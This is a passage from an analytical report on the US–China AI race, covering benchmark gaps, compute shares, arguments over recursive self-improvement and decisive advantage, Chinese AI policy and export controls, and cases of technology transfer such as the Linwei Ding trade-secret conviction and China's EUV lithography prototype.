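*How far behind are open models?* found that the gap was smallest around the time R1 came out, so it did not keep narrowing afterward. Later in 2025, CAISI compared R1 and two newer DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, and the American models did better, according to GovConExec's *NIST Review*. R1 was at a disadvantage because GPT-5 was seven months newer, but DeepSeek's V3.1 was about the same age as GPT-5 and was also behind.

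### Chips, adoption and military use

The American lead in compute is much larger than the lead in models. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers 500 large AI computing systems, based on public reports. In early 2025, about 75% of their combined performance was in the United States and 15% in China. These shares are rough, because the data covered only 10 to 20% of the world's total and Chinese owners publish little. The shares also reflect where machines are, not who uses them, so chips that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia don't count toward China's share.

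Spending plans give no sign that the ratio has since narrowed much. In February 2025 Alibaba pledged 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, over three years. The four American companies discussed above plan to spend up to $740 billion in 2026 alone.

A country with equally good models but a fifth of the chips can run only about a fifth as many copies at the same speed. As scaling01 points out, benchmarks don't measure this difference. They test whether a model can do a job, but a government at war or a company automating its offices also needs to know how many jobs its models can do at once.

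It is harder to say who leads in using AI. About a quarter of American businesses use it, according to Census Bureau survey figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). The China Internet Network Information Center, a state body, counted 515 million users of generative AI in mid-2025, or 36.5% of the population. These percentages can't be meaningfully compared, because the American survey counts businesses and the Chinese one counts people, some of whom may have used AI only for minor tasks. Neither survey measures how much work AI does.

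The best evidence on military use is still Maven's part in the war on Iran, but the figure of 1,000 targets in 24 hours measures speed, not accuracy. China has no comparable figure, partly because it has not fought a major war since 1979. The United States therefore has more combat experience with AI, but this does not show that Chinese systems would perform worse.

### The argument for a decisive advantage

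A lead of a few months would hardly matter in most industries. Some writers think that it could settle the contest in AI, because AI may improve the process that produces it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the possibility in *Superintelligence* (2014), and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied it to China in *Situational Awareness* (2024). The argument runs roughly as follows:

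1. AI systems will soon do most AI research themselves, a process called recursive self-improvement.
2. Progress in AI will then speed up greatly.
3. The country that reaches this point first will pull further ahead.
4. It will be able to turn its better AI into power over its rivals.
5. A rival that got there first would do the same, so it is dangerous to let one.

### Whether AI will speed up AI research

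According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, more than half the participants in a 2023 survey of AI experts gave at least a 50% chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. AI could speed up its own development through hardware as well as software, by helping to design better chips and manufacture more of them.

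By late 2026, AI systems were doing some of the work of AI research. OpenAI (2026) reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* that its agents completed unaided an estimated 46% of the research tasks handed to them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Their success rate was 79% at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing the code that serves models to users. Researchers chose which tasks to hand over, and a task of a few hours is a small piece of a project that lasts months. The results support the claim that AI can do a growing share of AI research, but they do not show how much faster the research as a whole has become.

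One reason for doubt is that researchers must test their ideas, and experiments take chips and time. Suppose that experiments take up half of a project. If AI did the other half instantly, the pace would double. To triple the pace, AI would have to eliminate two-thirds of the original time, so the experiments would also have to become shorter or fewer. AI might achieve both by writing more efficient code for the chips and choosing better experiments.

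Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure this limit in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They used data on four AI developers to estimate how easily research labour can replace compute. One version of their model suggested that it does so easily, but a version that allowed for the growing size of frontier experiments suggested that it hardly does. The evidence so far leaves the central question open.

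Arbel and Tokson argue that returns will diminish. Each further step in AI performance has usually required multiplying the resources used, and they expect chips, factories and electricity to set the eventual limits. China builds power stations quickly, which would help it if electricity became scarce. If chips are the limit instead, a sudden acceleration is less likely, but the United States, with five times China's compute, would get more of any acceleration that did occur.

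### How a constant lag becomes a larger gap

The leader can pull further ahead in ability even if its lead in months stays the same. Suppose both sides gain one point of ability a month, and the follower reaches every level six months after the leader. If the leader then reaches a level at which research speeds up and its pace triples, the follower continues at the old pace for six months until it reaches that level too. In those six months the leader gains 18 points and the follower gains six, so the gap grows from six points to 18.

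The last column of the table gives the gap in a more familiar unit, the length of task that a model can complete half the time. Length is measured by how long the task takes a person. Mozilla analysed such data from the evaluation group METR and found that the length had doubled every 5.5 months for closed models, so in the example a gain of 5.5 points doubles the task length.

| Months after the speed-up | Leader's level | Follower's level | Gap in points | Leader's tasks are longer by a factor of |
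| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 15 | 3 | 12 | 4.5 |
| 6 | 24 | 6 | 18 | 9.7 |
| 12 | 42 | 24 | 18 | 9.7 |

The follower is six months behind in every row, but the gap triples. If the follower never speeds up, it has 12 points after a year, and the leader's tasks are about 44 times as long as the follower's. The follower would have to cut its lag to two months to return the gap to its original size while the leader moves at triple speed.

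The result also depends on how long the acceleration lasts. If the leader runs into a bottleneck after six months and returns to its old pace, the follower advances at triple speed for the next six months, and the gap falls from 18 points back to 6. The leader would then have an unusually large advantage for several months, and would have to do something lasting with it in that time.

The main reason to doubt that a lead would last is that rivals copy advances quickly. R1 followed o1 by about four months, and Arbel and Tokson list published papers, departing researchers, espionage and the outputs of the leader's own models among the sources of imitation. They acknowledge that some leads last for decades, as in stealth aircraft and extreme ultraviolet lithography, where success depends on factories and on manufacturing skill that is hard to write down. AI models have been easier to copy. However,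 imitation may be slower if AI systems do the research inside one company, because fewer employees would know the methods and the company could delay releasing the results.

The gap between public models has not clearly widened so far. Epoch AI's summary put open-weight models about three months behind on average in October 2025. For the first months of 2026, Epoch AI found an average gap of four months, similar to the difference in ability between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In Raschka's figures, the lag fell from 95 days for Kimi K3 to 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, each measured when the model's weights were released. Mozilla's analysis found that the task length of open models was doubling every 3.9 months, faster than that of closed models.

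The rate of improvement varies more between companies than between the two countries. On the Epoch index, scaling01 found that Anthropic was gaining 25 points a year, against 16 for Z.ai and 14 each for OpenAI and Moonshot. Anthropic's figure falls to 18 without Mythos Preview, whose score scaling01 had to estimate. Anthropic could be starting to pull away, but the evidence is weak because the trend depends so much on one estimated score. Chinese developers also have tools for automating research. Kimi K3 matched Fable 5 at writing efficient code for AI chips, and such code lets researchers run more experiments on the same hardware.

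Nathan Lambert thinks the long-run gap between open and closed models depends more on economics than on ability, because revenue pays for the next generation of models (*My bets on open models, mid-2026*, Interconnects, 2026). That would favour the American companies as long as customers pay their higher prices.

### Whether better AI would give power over rivals

Aschenbrenner's main example of a decisive technological lead is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had one of the world's largest armies, but the American-led coalition had better sensors, guided weapons and early stealth aircraft, and won the ground war in 100 hours with few losses. In his view, the coalition's technology was two or three decades ahead. If AI compressed decades of research into a few years, a lead of months in AI could become a lead of decades in weapons.

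The coalition, however, had already built its aircraft and trained its pilots. A better design has no effect until someone manufactures and deploys it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites sceptics who expect procurement and production to slow the effects of even brilliant ideas.

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that countries rose during past industrial revolutions by spreading a general-purpose technology more widely than their rivals did, and that inventing it or dominating the newest industry mattered less. In the late nineteenth century Germany led in the chemical industry, but the United States became the leading economy by using machine tools across many kinds of manufacturing, helped by a large supply of ordinary mechanical engineers. In the late twentieth century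 Japan led in consumer electronics and in important parts of the chip industry, but American firms adopted computers more widely.

On this view, a few months' lead in models matters less than whether hospitals, factories and local governments can use them. Ding has also argued that China is worse at spreading technology than at inventing it, so this view does not make China the likely winner. His history is a weaker guide to AI because earlier machines needed trained people to install and run them. An AI system that can do an engineer's work might do much of that itself, though it could not pour concrete or change a hospital's purchasing rules.

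Some uses of AI can affect security even if few organisations adopt them. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the organisations to which Anthropic gave Mythos Preview in 2026 used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. An attacker with sole access to such a model could have exploited those flaws instead. About five months after Mythos Preview, anyone could download GLM-5.3, which had a similar ability to build complete attacks by itself. This is probably the best evidence that a lead of months can matter for security. The lead gave defenders time to repair their systems, but it came nowhere near giving the United States power over a rival state.

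Nuclear weapons are the hardest obstacle to a decisive American lead. A country that could destroy its rival's missiles and submarines before they were used, or shoot down every missile, might be able to dictate terms. Arbel and Tokson doubt that advanced AI could make either possible, because many Chinese nuclear systems are not connected to networks and would be hard to disrupt by hacking. The political scientist James Fearon expects countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome. But a government that merely fears its deterrent will fail may be quicker to fire in a crisis.

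Rivals could also act before the leader's advantage was complete. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe a condition they call mutual assured AI malfunction. A state that sees a rival bidding for AI dominance can spy on the project, corrupt its training runs through cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. Because each side knows the other can do this, neither should expect a bid for sole control to succeed. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang compare this condition with nuclear deterrence and argue that it already roughly describes the position of the major powers.

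Nuclear deterrence depends on an attack being hard to miss, whereas automated AI research could begin in data centres that already serve ordinary customers. A rival would have to notice it, decide that it had gone too far and strike in time. Bombing a data centre in Texas would also risk war with a nuclear power, so the threat may not be believable. Covert sabotage is more plausible, but it might only delay the project. The threat of sabotage therefore makes a decisive advantage harder to gain but still possible, and it adds a new way for a war to begin.

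### Whether the rival would do the same

The claim that a rival would seize the same advantage turns a forecast about technology into a reason to hurry. That claim depends partly on what China's government wants, which is uncertain, and partly on every earlier step in the argument. If the need to run experiments limits automated research, it does so in China as well as in the United States, and Chinese developers would have fewer chips to run them on. American nuclear submarines would be at least as hard to neutralise as Chinese ones. Anyone who doubts that the United States could use a lead in AI to gain control over China should therefore doubt at least as strongly that China could do the same to the United States, and has less reason to accept great risks to gain the lead first.

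## How China describes the competition

The Chinese government's publications on AI mix three aims: leading the world in the technology, spreading it through the economy, and ending China's dependence on foreign suppliers. Only the first is a goal in a race, since China could put AI into every factory and build all its own chips while still trailing another country in the technology.

### What the official plans ask for

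The 2017 plan comes closest to describing AI as a race. In DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the State Council, China's cabinet, calls AI "a new focus of international competition" and wants China to build a "first-mover advantage". The plan aimed for Chinese AI to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020 and lead the world in some areas by 2025. By 2030, China was to be the world's "primary AI innovation center", with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan, compared with a 2020 target of 150 billion. The State Council also acknowledged that China lacked, among other things, original theory, core algorithms and high-end chips.

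The current policy, known as "AI+", is mostly about adoption. When the State Council (2025) issued it in August 2025, it set a target for smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves) to reach a "penetration rate" above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030. These percentages are hard to interpret, since a phone with a built-in assistant might count for as much as a factory run by agents. The policy covers farming, elder care, courses for students and much else. It also promotes self-reliance by supporting Chinese AI chips, the software that runs on them and very large computing clusters. In a related manufacturing policy, which CSET translated, officials want both "secure and reliable supply" and an industry that ranks among the world's largest.

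According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, AI+ does not mention artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. The five-year plan of March 2026 does, but only in a call to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Transformer considers this wording cautious, and adds that the Chinese term is closer to "general-purpose AI" and less loaded than the English one. Still, the phrase goes slightly further than AI+, published seven months earlier.

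Beijing does not appear to have dropped its 2017 goal of leading in AI by 2030, which is still four years away. *Intelligent everything*, a paper from the Australian research centre USSC, treats AI+ as a continuation of the 2017 plan. If Jeffrey Ding is right that countries rise by spreading a technology widely, adoption may also be a good way to get ahead.

Among Chinese texts, diplomatic ones are the furthest from describing AI as a race. The Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025, published in Digital Watch's *China’s Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), describes AI as "an international public good that benefits mankind". Organisers released it at a conference in Shanghai just as the US government published its own AI Action Plan, which opens by describing the United States as being in a race for "global dominance". Xi Jinping also emphasised cooperation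 at the same conference a year later, in July 2026, when he called for open source and announced a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization.

These statements are weak evidence of what Beijing wants at home. China is under chip controls, so it has good reason to tell foreign governments that AI belongs to everyone, because the claim makes the controls look unfair. Chinese companies also gain customers abroad if other countries rely on open Chinese models.

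### Who promotes the idea of a race

In *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*, a 2025 article for The Wire China, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge and independent researcher Kristy Loke argue that American companies are running the race to AGI and using the prospect of Chinese AGI to justify it. They write that most of Beijing's influential policy advisers do not think AGI is imminent, and that China's leaders have not made it a national priority. They found no sign of a Chinese crash programme to build AGI comparable to the Manhattan Project, which built the American atomic bomb.

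Ó hÉigeartaigh also co-wrote the research behind the Transformer article, which traces how American companies have used the story. In 2017, Sam Altman of OpenAI reportedly warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI needed billions of dollars of public money to compete. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. When the Trump administration asked for comments on its AI plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and brought it into every proposal, including one for looser copyright rules for training data.

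Companies that want opposite policies both appeal to competition with China. Anthropic has asked for tighter chip controls to keep China from building powerful AI first, while Nvidia calls the controls misguided and says America wins by selling its technology to the world. Because the same argument is used to support both positions, it is probably little help in choosing between them. But the companies' motives aren't evidence about China, and a company with a product to sell can still be right about it.

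Some Chinese scholars reject the race framing too. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing calls it "deeply misleading" because supply chains, researchers and open-source projects still cross borders. The strong version of the framing may have started in the United States, but Xiao also writes in *Beyond the AI Race* that the framing is changing how officials, companies and the public in both countries see the relationship.

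### Evidence that China is competing

Ó hÉigeartaigh disputes that China is seeking a decisive advantage in AI, but he does not claim that China isn't competing. He still calls it plausible that a leader could at some point hold its advantage indefinitely, in a passage from his paper *The Most Dangerous Fiction* quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025).

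The best evidence against him comes from Chinese companies. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu (Z.ai) and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, and Amadori and colleagues cite a Bloomberg report that Alibaba's chief executive called it the company's primary objective. So the race to AGI is not purely American, at least in what executives say. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, accepted this in written testimony to a committee of the US Congress, but argued that Chinese policymakers and the industry as a whole are more focused on "running several different AI races", such as those for efficiency and adoption.

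Transformer plays down the companies' ambitions by comparing the roughly $2 billion that Zhipu has raised with the $13 billion that Microsoft has put into OpenAI. Choosing Zhipu exaggerates the gap, and Alibaba's three-year pledge of $53 billion is a fairer guide to what a large Chinese company can spend. Stanford University's AI Index put total private AI investment in 2025 at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China.

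The Chinese figure leaves out much of the state's money, which often reaches companies through government investment funds. Nobody has a reliable total. The State Council asks for more state money in AI+, including "patient capital" that can wait years for a return. But funding AI is not the same as running a state project to build AGI. Such a project would require pooling the country's computing power, and Transformer points out that Beijing has made no concerted effort to do this.

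The hardest part of the dispute is deciding how much to infer from China's focus on adoption. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that betting everything on ever-larger models would make little sense for developers with fewer advanced chips and less capital. A government that badly wanted AGI but could not get the chips might therefore behave much like one that was content with adoption. If so, China's restraint is partly a result of the export controls and might end if they were lifted.

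In September 2025, China's internet regulator told companies including Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, to stop testing and ordering a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. A government in a hurry to reach AGI would probably have let them buy every chip they could. Beijing instead prioritized self-reliance, even though that put its own developers at some disadvantage.

The evidence of rivalry is stronger in military AI. In the 2017 plan's section on "military-civilian integration", the State Council calls for AI to support command, decision-making and defence equipment, and for regular channels between universities, companies and the arms industry. AI+ includes a short passage on using AI for "maintaining and shaping national security". These passages state intentions and do not show how much progress the Chinese armed forces have made. None of these aims depends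 on AGI, so the two countries could compete over military AI even if Beijing never tried to build a superintelligence.

Judging by the published evidence, Ó hÉigeartaigh is right about the government's priorities but less convincing about the companies. His claim also applies only to the present. If Beijing did decide to race, it would start close to the front, because Chinese developers are only about three to eight months behind on most tests.

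### What China stops from leaving

China seems more like a rival in its restrictions on technology exports than in its speeches. It has its own list of technologies that companies may not export freely. In 2020 officials added the kind of algorithm that recommends videos to users, which gave them a say in any sale of TikTok.

Chinese authorities went further in April 2026, when the National Development and Reform Commission, the main economic planning agency, ordered Meta to unwind its purchase of the start-up behind Manus, an AI agent that browses the web and writes reports. The Chinese start-up launched Manus in March 2025 and raised $75 million in a round led by Benchmark, an American investor. It then moved to Singapore and laid off most of its staff in China. The move let it get around American limits on investment in Chinese AI companies, according to China Money Network's *China Blocks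 Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026). Meta announced on 29 December 2025 that it was buying the company for more than $2 billion.

Meta complied. By June it had cut Manus off from its data systems, and the founders were looking for $1 billion to buy the company back (Stan, 2026, *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal*). By early September Manus was independent again under its original founders, according to TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026). Reports differ on who owns it. Song Sihang's *Manus独立了，却错过了Agent窗口期* (2026), on the Chinese business site Huxiu, reports that Tencent, ZhenFund and other earlier Chinese shareholders bought it back. China Money Network's *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion Deal* (2026) describes the ownership as unresolved.

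The order probably kept little technology in China. Song points out that Manus ran on other companies' models and open-source software, and that its technical framework was fairly easy to copy. Meta also had about four months to learn from Manus's staff, and the order cannot undo that. The order matters more as a warning to other founders, who now know that being based in Singapore will not free a company built in China to sell itself to an American one.

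Chinese officials have also made it harder for AI specialists to leave the country. Since early 2026 they have restricted foreign travel by leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. On 15 September the government introduced exit bans for people it considers a danger to industrial or technological security (The New Indian Express, *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, 2026). The rules can keep engineers, company founders and other specialists in China, according to Prior's *China's New Exit Controls On Tech Talent And Capital Rattle Global Firms* (2026).

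Two weeks later, according to Bloomberg's sources, Beijing extended the limits to the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives, who now need permission even for a short trip abroad. The sources also said that Beijing plans to add more people to the list. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the report, links the policy to officials' alarm over the Manus sale. It also relays Bloomberg's warning that ambitious specialists may have to choose between staying in China and leaving early in their careers. The limits could therefore keep current researchers in China but drive away the next generation.

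China's strongest controls are on minerals. It refines more than 90% of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in powerful magnets for cars, wind turbines and missiles. In October 2025 Beijing claimed authority over foreign goods made with Chinese rare earths, its own version of Washington's foreign direct product rule. After trade talks with Washington it suspended that measure, along with a ban on selling certain chipmaking metals to the United States. Details of the current position come from Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) and Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026):

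| Chinese measure | What it covers | Position in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Licences, April 2025 | Seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium | In force |
| Wider controls, October 2025 | Five more rare earths, some refining technology, some battery materials, and foreign goods made with Chinese rare earths | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| Ban on sales to the United States, 2024 | Gallium, germanium, antimony and very hard materials | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
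| Ban on sales to the US military, 2024 | All goods with both civilian and military uses | In force |

Both suspensions first ran for a year, and in November 2026 Beijing extended each by only two months. A Chinese trade researcher quoted by Global Times called the metals extension a sign of goodwill. The short extension also gives Beijing leverage, because it can let the controls return in January if it dislikes the progress of trade talks. The same threat worked in July 2025, when Washington gave way on chip-design software.

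## Know-how, people and trade secrets

China's exit bans treat an engineer's knowledge as something that can leave the country with the engineer. Technology is transferred only when the recipient gains the ability to use it, so a company that steals a blueprint it cannot build from has gained information but not yet the technology.

How much a recipient can do depends on whether it receives goods, access or knowledge. The buyer of a chip can use it but usually can't make another. Access lets the recipient use something that stays with its owner, such as a rented chip in a remote data centre, but the owner can end that access. Knowledge lets the recipient make or do something without further help, and nobody can take it back.

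| Channel | What moves | Is it lawful? | Who could stop it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People who change jobs or countries | Knowledge, much of it unwritten | Usually, unless they pass on secrets or controlled technology | Employers, visa offices, governments that ban exit |
| Published research | Written knowledge | Yes | Authors and their employers, before publication |
| Copied company files | Written knowledge | No, if they contain trade secrets | The company's security staff |
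| Chips and chipmaking machines | Goods | Yes, with a licence where the rules require one | Export agencies, manufacturers, dealers |
| Rented computing power | Access | Depends on the customer and the licence rules | Data-centre owners, BIS |
| Answers of existing models | Access, which training can turn into knowledge | Not in itself illegal, but often against the developer's terms | The developer |
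| Published model weights | Knowledge in the form of a file | Yes | The developer, before release |
| Stolen model weights | Knowledge in the form of a file | No | The developer's security staff |

### Knowledge that is hard to write down

The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi call knowledge explicit if people can store it and pass it on in documents or computer files, according to Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*. Tacit knowledge is skill gained by practice that documents do not fully convey. An engineer who has watched hundreds of training runs may notice early that one is going wrong and know which setting to change, without being able to give a rule for either.

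The sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi studied how people learn to design nuclear weapons. The physicists of the Manhattan Project first thought that the hard part would be producing plutonium or enriched uranium. Edward Teller recalled that Eugene Wigner advised him not to join Los Alamos, the laboratory that was to design the bomb, because the job would be too easy. Los Alamos eventually needed several thousand staff, many for engineering tasks that the physicists had underestimated, as MacKenzie and Spinardi recounted in The Independent. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) concluded in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that if design work stopped and nobody trained new designers, nuclear weapons would in an important, though qualified, sense be uninvented, and that a country that wanted them again would have to repeat part of the original invention.

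Much of the tacit knowledge behind a nuclear weapon comes in building it, and designing one seems to require less. In the 1960s, the American laboratory at Livermore asked three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons to design one from unclassified sources, according to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*. They produced a credible design within about three years, but they never had to build it. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* lists what else a country needs, including processing plants, specialists in materials and electronics, and institutions that can manage a large construction project.

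Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli made a related argument about China in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, a 2019 article in the journal International Security. Before the First World War, Germany soon learned to build battleships like Britain's Dreadnought. China has had a much harder time matching the American F-22 stealth fighter, despite years of reverse engineering and espionage, and at first had to fly its own J-20 with Russian engines. Gilli and Gilli argue that this is because weapons have become far more complex. A change to one part of a modern fighter causes problems in others, and the experience of solving them is spread across many teams and companies, so a spy cannot easily collect it. A country also needs a strong industry of its own before it can use what it copies.

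AI models are easier to copy than bombs or fighters. A developer can try out a borrowed idea on a small model within days, while a bomb designer gets few tests and an aircraft designer has to build the aircraft. DeepSeek matched OpenAI's first reasoning model in about four months without instructions. China also benefits from the kind of strong domestic industry that Gilli and Gilli describe. It has dozens of developers who have trained large models themselves, so a hint that a method works may help them more than a complete set of plans would help a beginner.

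Model weights don't fit neatly into either tacit or codified knowledge. Nobody can write out what a model has learned as instructions, yet anyone with the file can copy it perfectly. The developer's staff keep the skill of training the model, so a company that obtains only the weights may be unable to build the model's successor. Tacit knowledge matters most for the chips, the machines that make them and the large computer systems that combine them.

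### When a conversation counts as an export

American export law covers knowledge as well as goods. Under the Export Administration Regulations, a company that reveals controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is exporting it to that person's country. Lawyers call this a deemed export. A chip designer in California needs a licence before its staff can explain how to produce a controlled chip to a colleague who is a Chinese citizen on a work visa, just as it would to post the drawings to Shanghai. It needs no licence if the colleague has a green card, because the rule does not treat permanent residents as foreign persons.

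The rule's reach depends on the list of controlled items, which includes technology for developing and producing advanced chips but generally not methods of training AI models. An American AI company can therefore usually discuss its training methods with Chinese employees in its own offices without a licence. Since October 2022 the Regulations have also required US citizens and permanent residents to get a licence before helping certain Chinese plants make advanced chips, even if they contribute only their experience.

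Published information falls outside the Regulations. Information counts as published once its owner has made it available to the public without limits on passing it on, for example in a journal or on a website. A similar exemption covers fundamental research, meaning research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results the researchers intend to publish and on which they have accepted no secrecy restrictions. A professor can discuss such work with a Chinese doctoral student before the paper comes out. But if a company pays for the project and gains the right to withhold the results, the same conversation may need a licence.

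The exemption reflects a policy that the Reagan administration adopted in 1985, under which the government would classify any fundamental research it needed to keep secret and leave the rest open. This has given Chinese developers access to a great deal of American AI research. Researchers at Google published the transformer, the network design behind most current language models, in 2017, and Chinese developers could use it as freely as American ones. Controls on such papers would also have slowed American researchers, who build on the same literature and increasingly on Chinese work. Companies' decisions to publish less about their methods have probably restricted the flow of AI research more than export law has.

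### The Google engineer Linwei Ding

Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 as a software engineer working on its supercomputing data centres. From the spring of 2022, Ding copied text from internal documents into a notes application on a company laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded them to a personal cloud account. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* reports the government's count of 1,255 documents, an estimated 14,000 pages, transferred by the spring of 2023. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* gives a smaller figure of more than 2,000 pages containing AI trade secrets. In December 2023, less than two weeks before resigning, Ding downloaded the stolen secrets to a personal computer.

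The trade secrets described hardware and software for training and running large models: Google's own AI chips, its systems of graphics processors, a custom network card and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of a young Chinese company and founded another, Zhisuan. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. He also promoted his experience at Google, according to a State Department statement reported in ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

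Ding's lawyers argued that the documents were not legally trade secrets and that prosecutors were turning Google's employee rules into criminal law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026). But in January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding of seven counts of theft of trade secrets and seven of economic espionage.

Economic espionage requires proof that the defendant intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria ruled that prosecutors had not proved this and overturned the seven espionage convictions, leaving the theft convictions in place, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Ding had finished uploading the files in spring 2023, but the evidence of plans to work with Chinese state bodies came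 from that autumn. Even then, in Chhabria's view, it suggested only "an intent to make money off the Chinese government", according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). Prosecutors replied that the December download was part of the same scheme, but Chhabria answered that they had not argued at trial that the download was itself a theft.

Miller (2026) reports in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* that the engineer was sentenced to one year in prison minus a day, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution. Miller gives the fine as $2,500, while Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) puts it at $25,000. The prison term was short compared with the 46 months another engineer received for stealing missile-detection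 technology (US Department of Justice, *Bay Area Man Sentenced to Nearly 4 Years in Prison*).

The Justice Department is appealing the acquittals, according to ABC News, and Ding is appealing the convictions, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. On 19 October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, along with MiraclePlus, a start-up programme that had given it seed money, and three entities linked to MiraclePlus. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) explains that a law signed in January 2023 requires sanctions on foreign people and companies that take part in or benefit from significant theft of American trade secrets. China's commerce ministry responded to the sanctions by saying that the country's achievements in AI had nothing to do with stolen secrets.

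The theft convictions establish that Ding took the documents, but not that anyone in China built a computer from them, which prosecutors did not have to show. A company that tried to copy Google's chips would also have needed a foundry able to make them.

### The Chinese lithography prototype

The Dutch company ASML has never sold an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine to a customer in China. In Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025), two people with knowledge of a secret project said that former ASML engineers had built a prototype in Shenzhen by reverse-engineering ASML's machines. They said the team completed it in early 2025, and that it generated EUV light but had not made a working chip. The Chinese government wanted working chips from it by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

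Almost everything known about the machine comes from anonymous sources. Chinese authorities and Huawei, which reportedly coordinates the work, did not respond to Reuters. Documents support parts of the account. A recruitment drive begun in 2019 offered chip experts abroad signing bonuses starting at 3 million to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000), according to government papers. A Shanghai team led by Lin Nan, ASML's former head of light-source technology, applied for eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months, according to patent filings. Auction listings show older ASML equipment for sale in China as recently as October 2025. These records make the report more believable, but they provide little evidence of how well the prototype works.

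The sources' description of the staff fits the theory of tacit knowledge well. They said that reverse-engineering the machine would have been nearly impossible without the ASML veterans. Recruiters sought out recently retired, Chinese-born engineers, some of whom worked in the laboratory under false names. About 100 recent graduates take apart and reassemble lithography parts while a camera films each desk. This looks like an attempt to record skills that nobody has written down. The weakest part of the prototype is reportedly its optics. ASML gets its optics from the German company Carl Zeiss, so its former employees would not necessarily know how to make the mirrors.

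More recent evidence has not changed the picture much. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) reports that the prototype had still produced no chips in August 2026. In the autumn, a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, unveiled an EUV light source that it said was built with 90% domestic components. *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) notes that the light source's reported performance was far below what a chip factory needs. Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, a specialist Jo interviewed, suspected that such announcements were partly meant to persuade Washington that its restrictions were pointless.

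ASML built its first working EUV prototype in 2001, and chipmakers began commercial production with its machines in 2019. An analyst cited in Tom's Hardware's *China's EUV technology 'at a similar stage to ASML in 2004'* puts China about 15 years from commercial production if it moves at ASML's pace. China may move faster, since it knows that the method works and can study existing machines. Low, Turner and Dean (2026), in *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, still take the late 2030s as the starting point for any forecast of large-scale commercial use. They note that each EUV machine has more than 100,000 components and that ASML relies on 5,100 suppliers. Their forecast is consistent with Reuters' sources, because a laboratory could make a few working chips in 2030 and still need most of a decade to build a machine that a factory can run every day.

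ASML has little power over where its former engineers work. European privacy laws limit how far it can track them, and confidentiality agreements are hard to enforce across borders. In 2019 ASML won an $845 million judgment against a former engineer accused of stealing trade secrets. He filed for bankruptcy and, according to court documents cited by Reuters, continues to operate in Beijing with support from the Chinese government.

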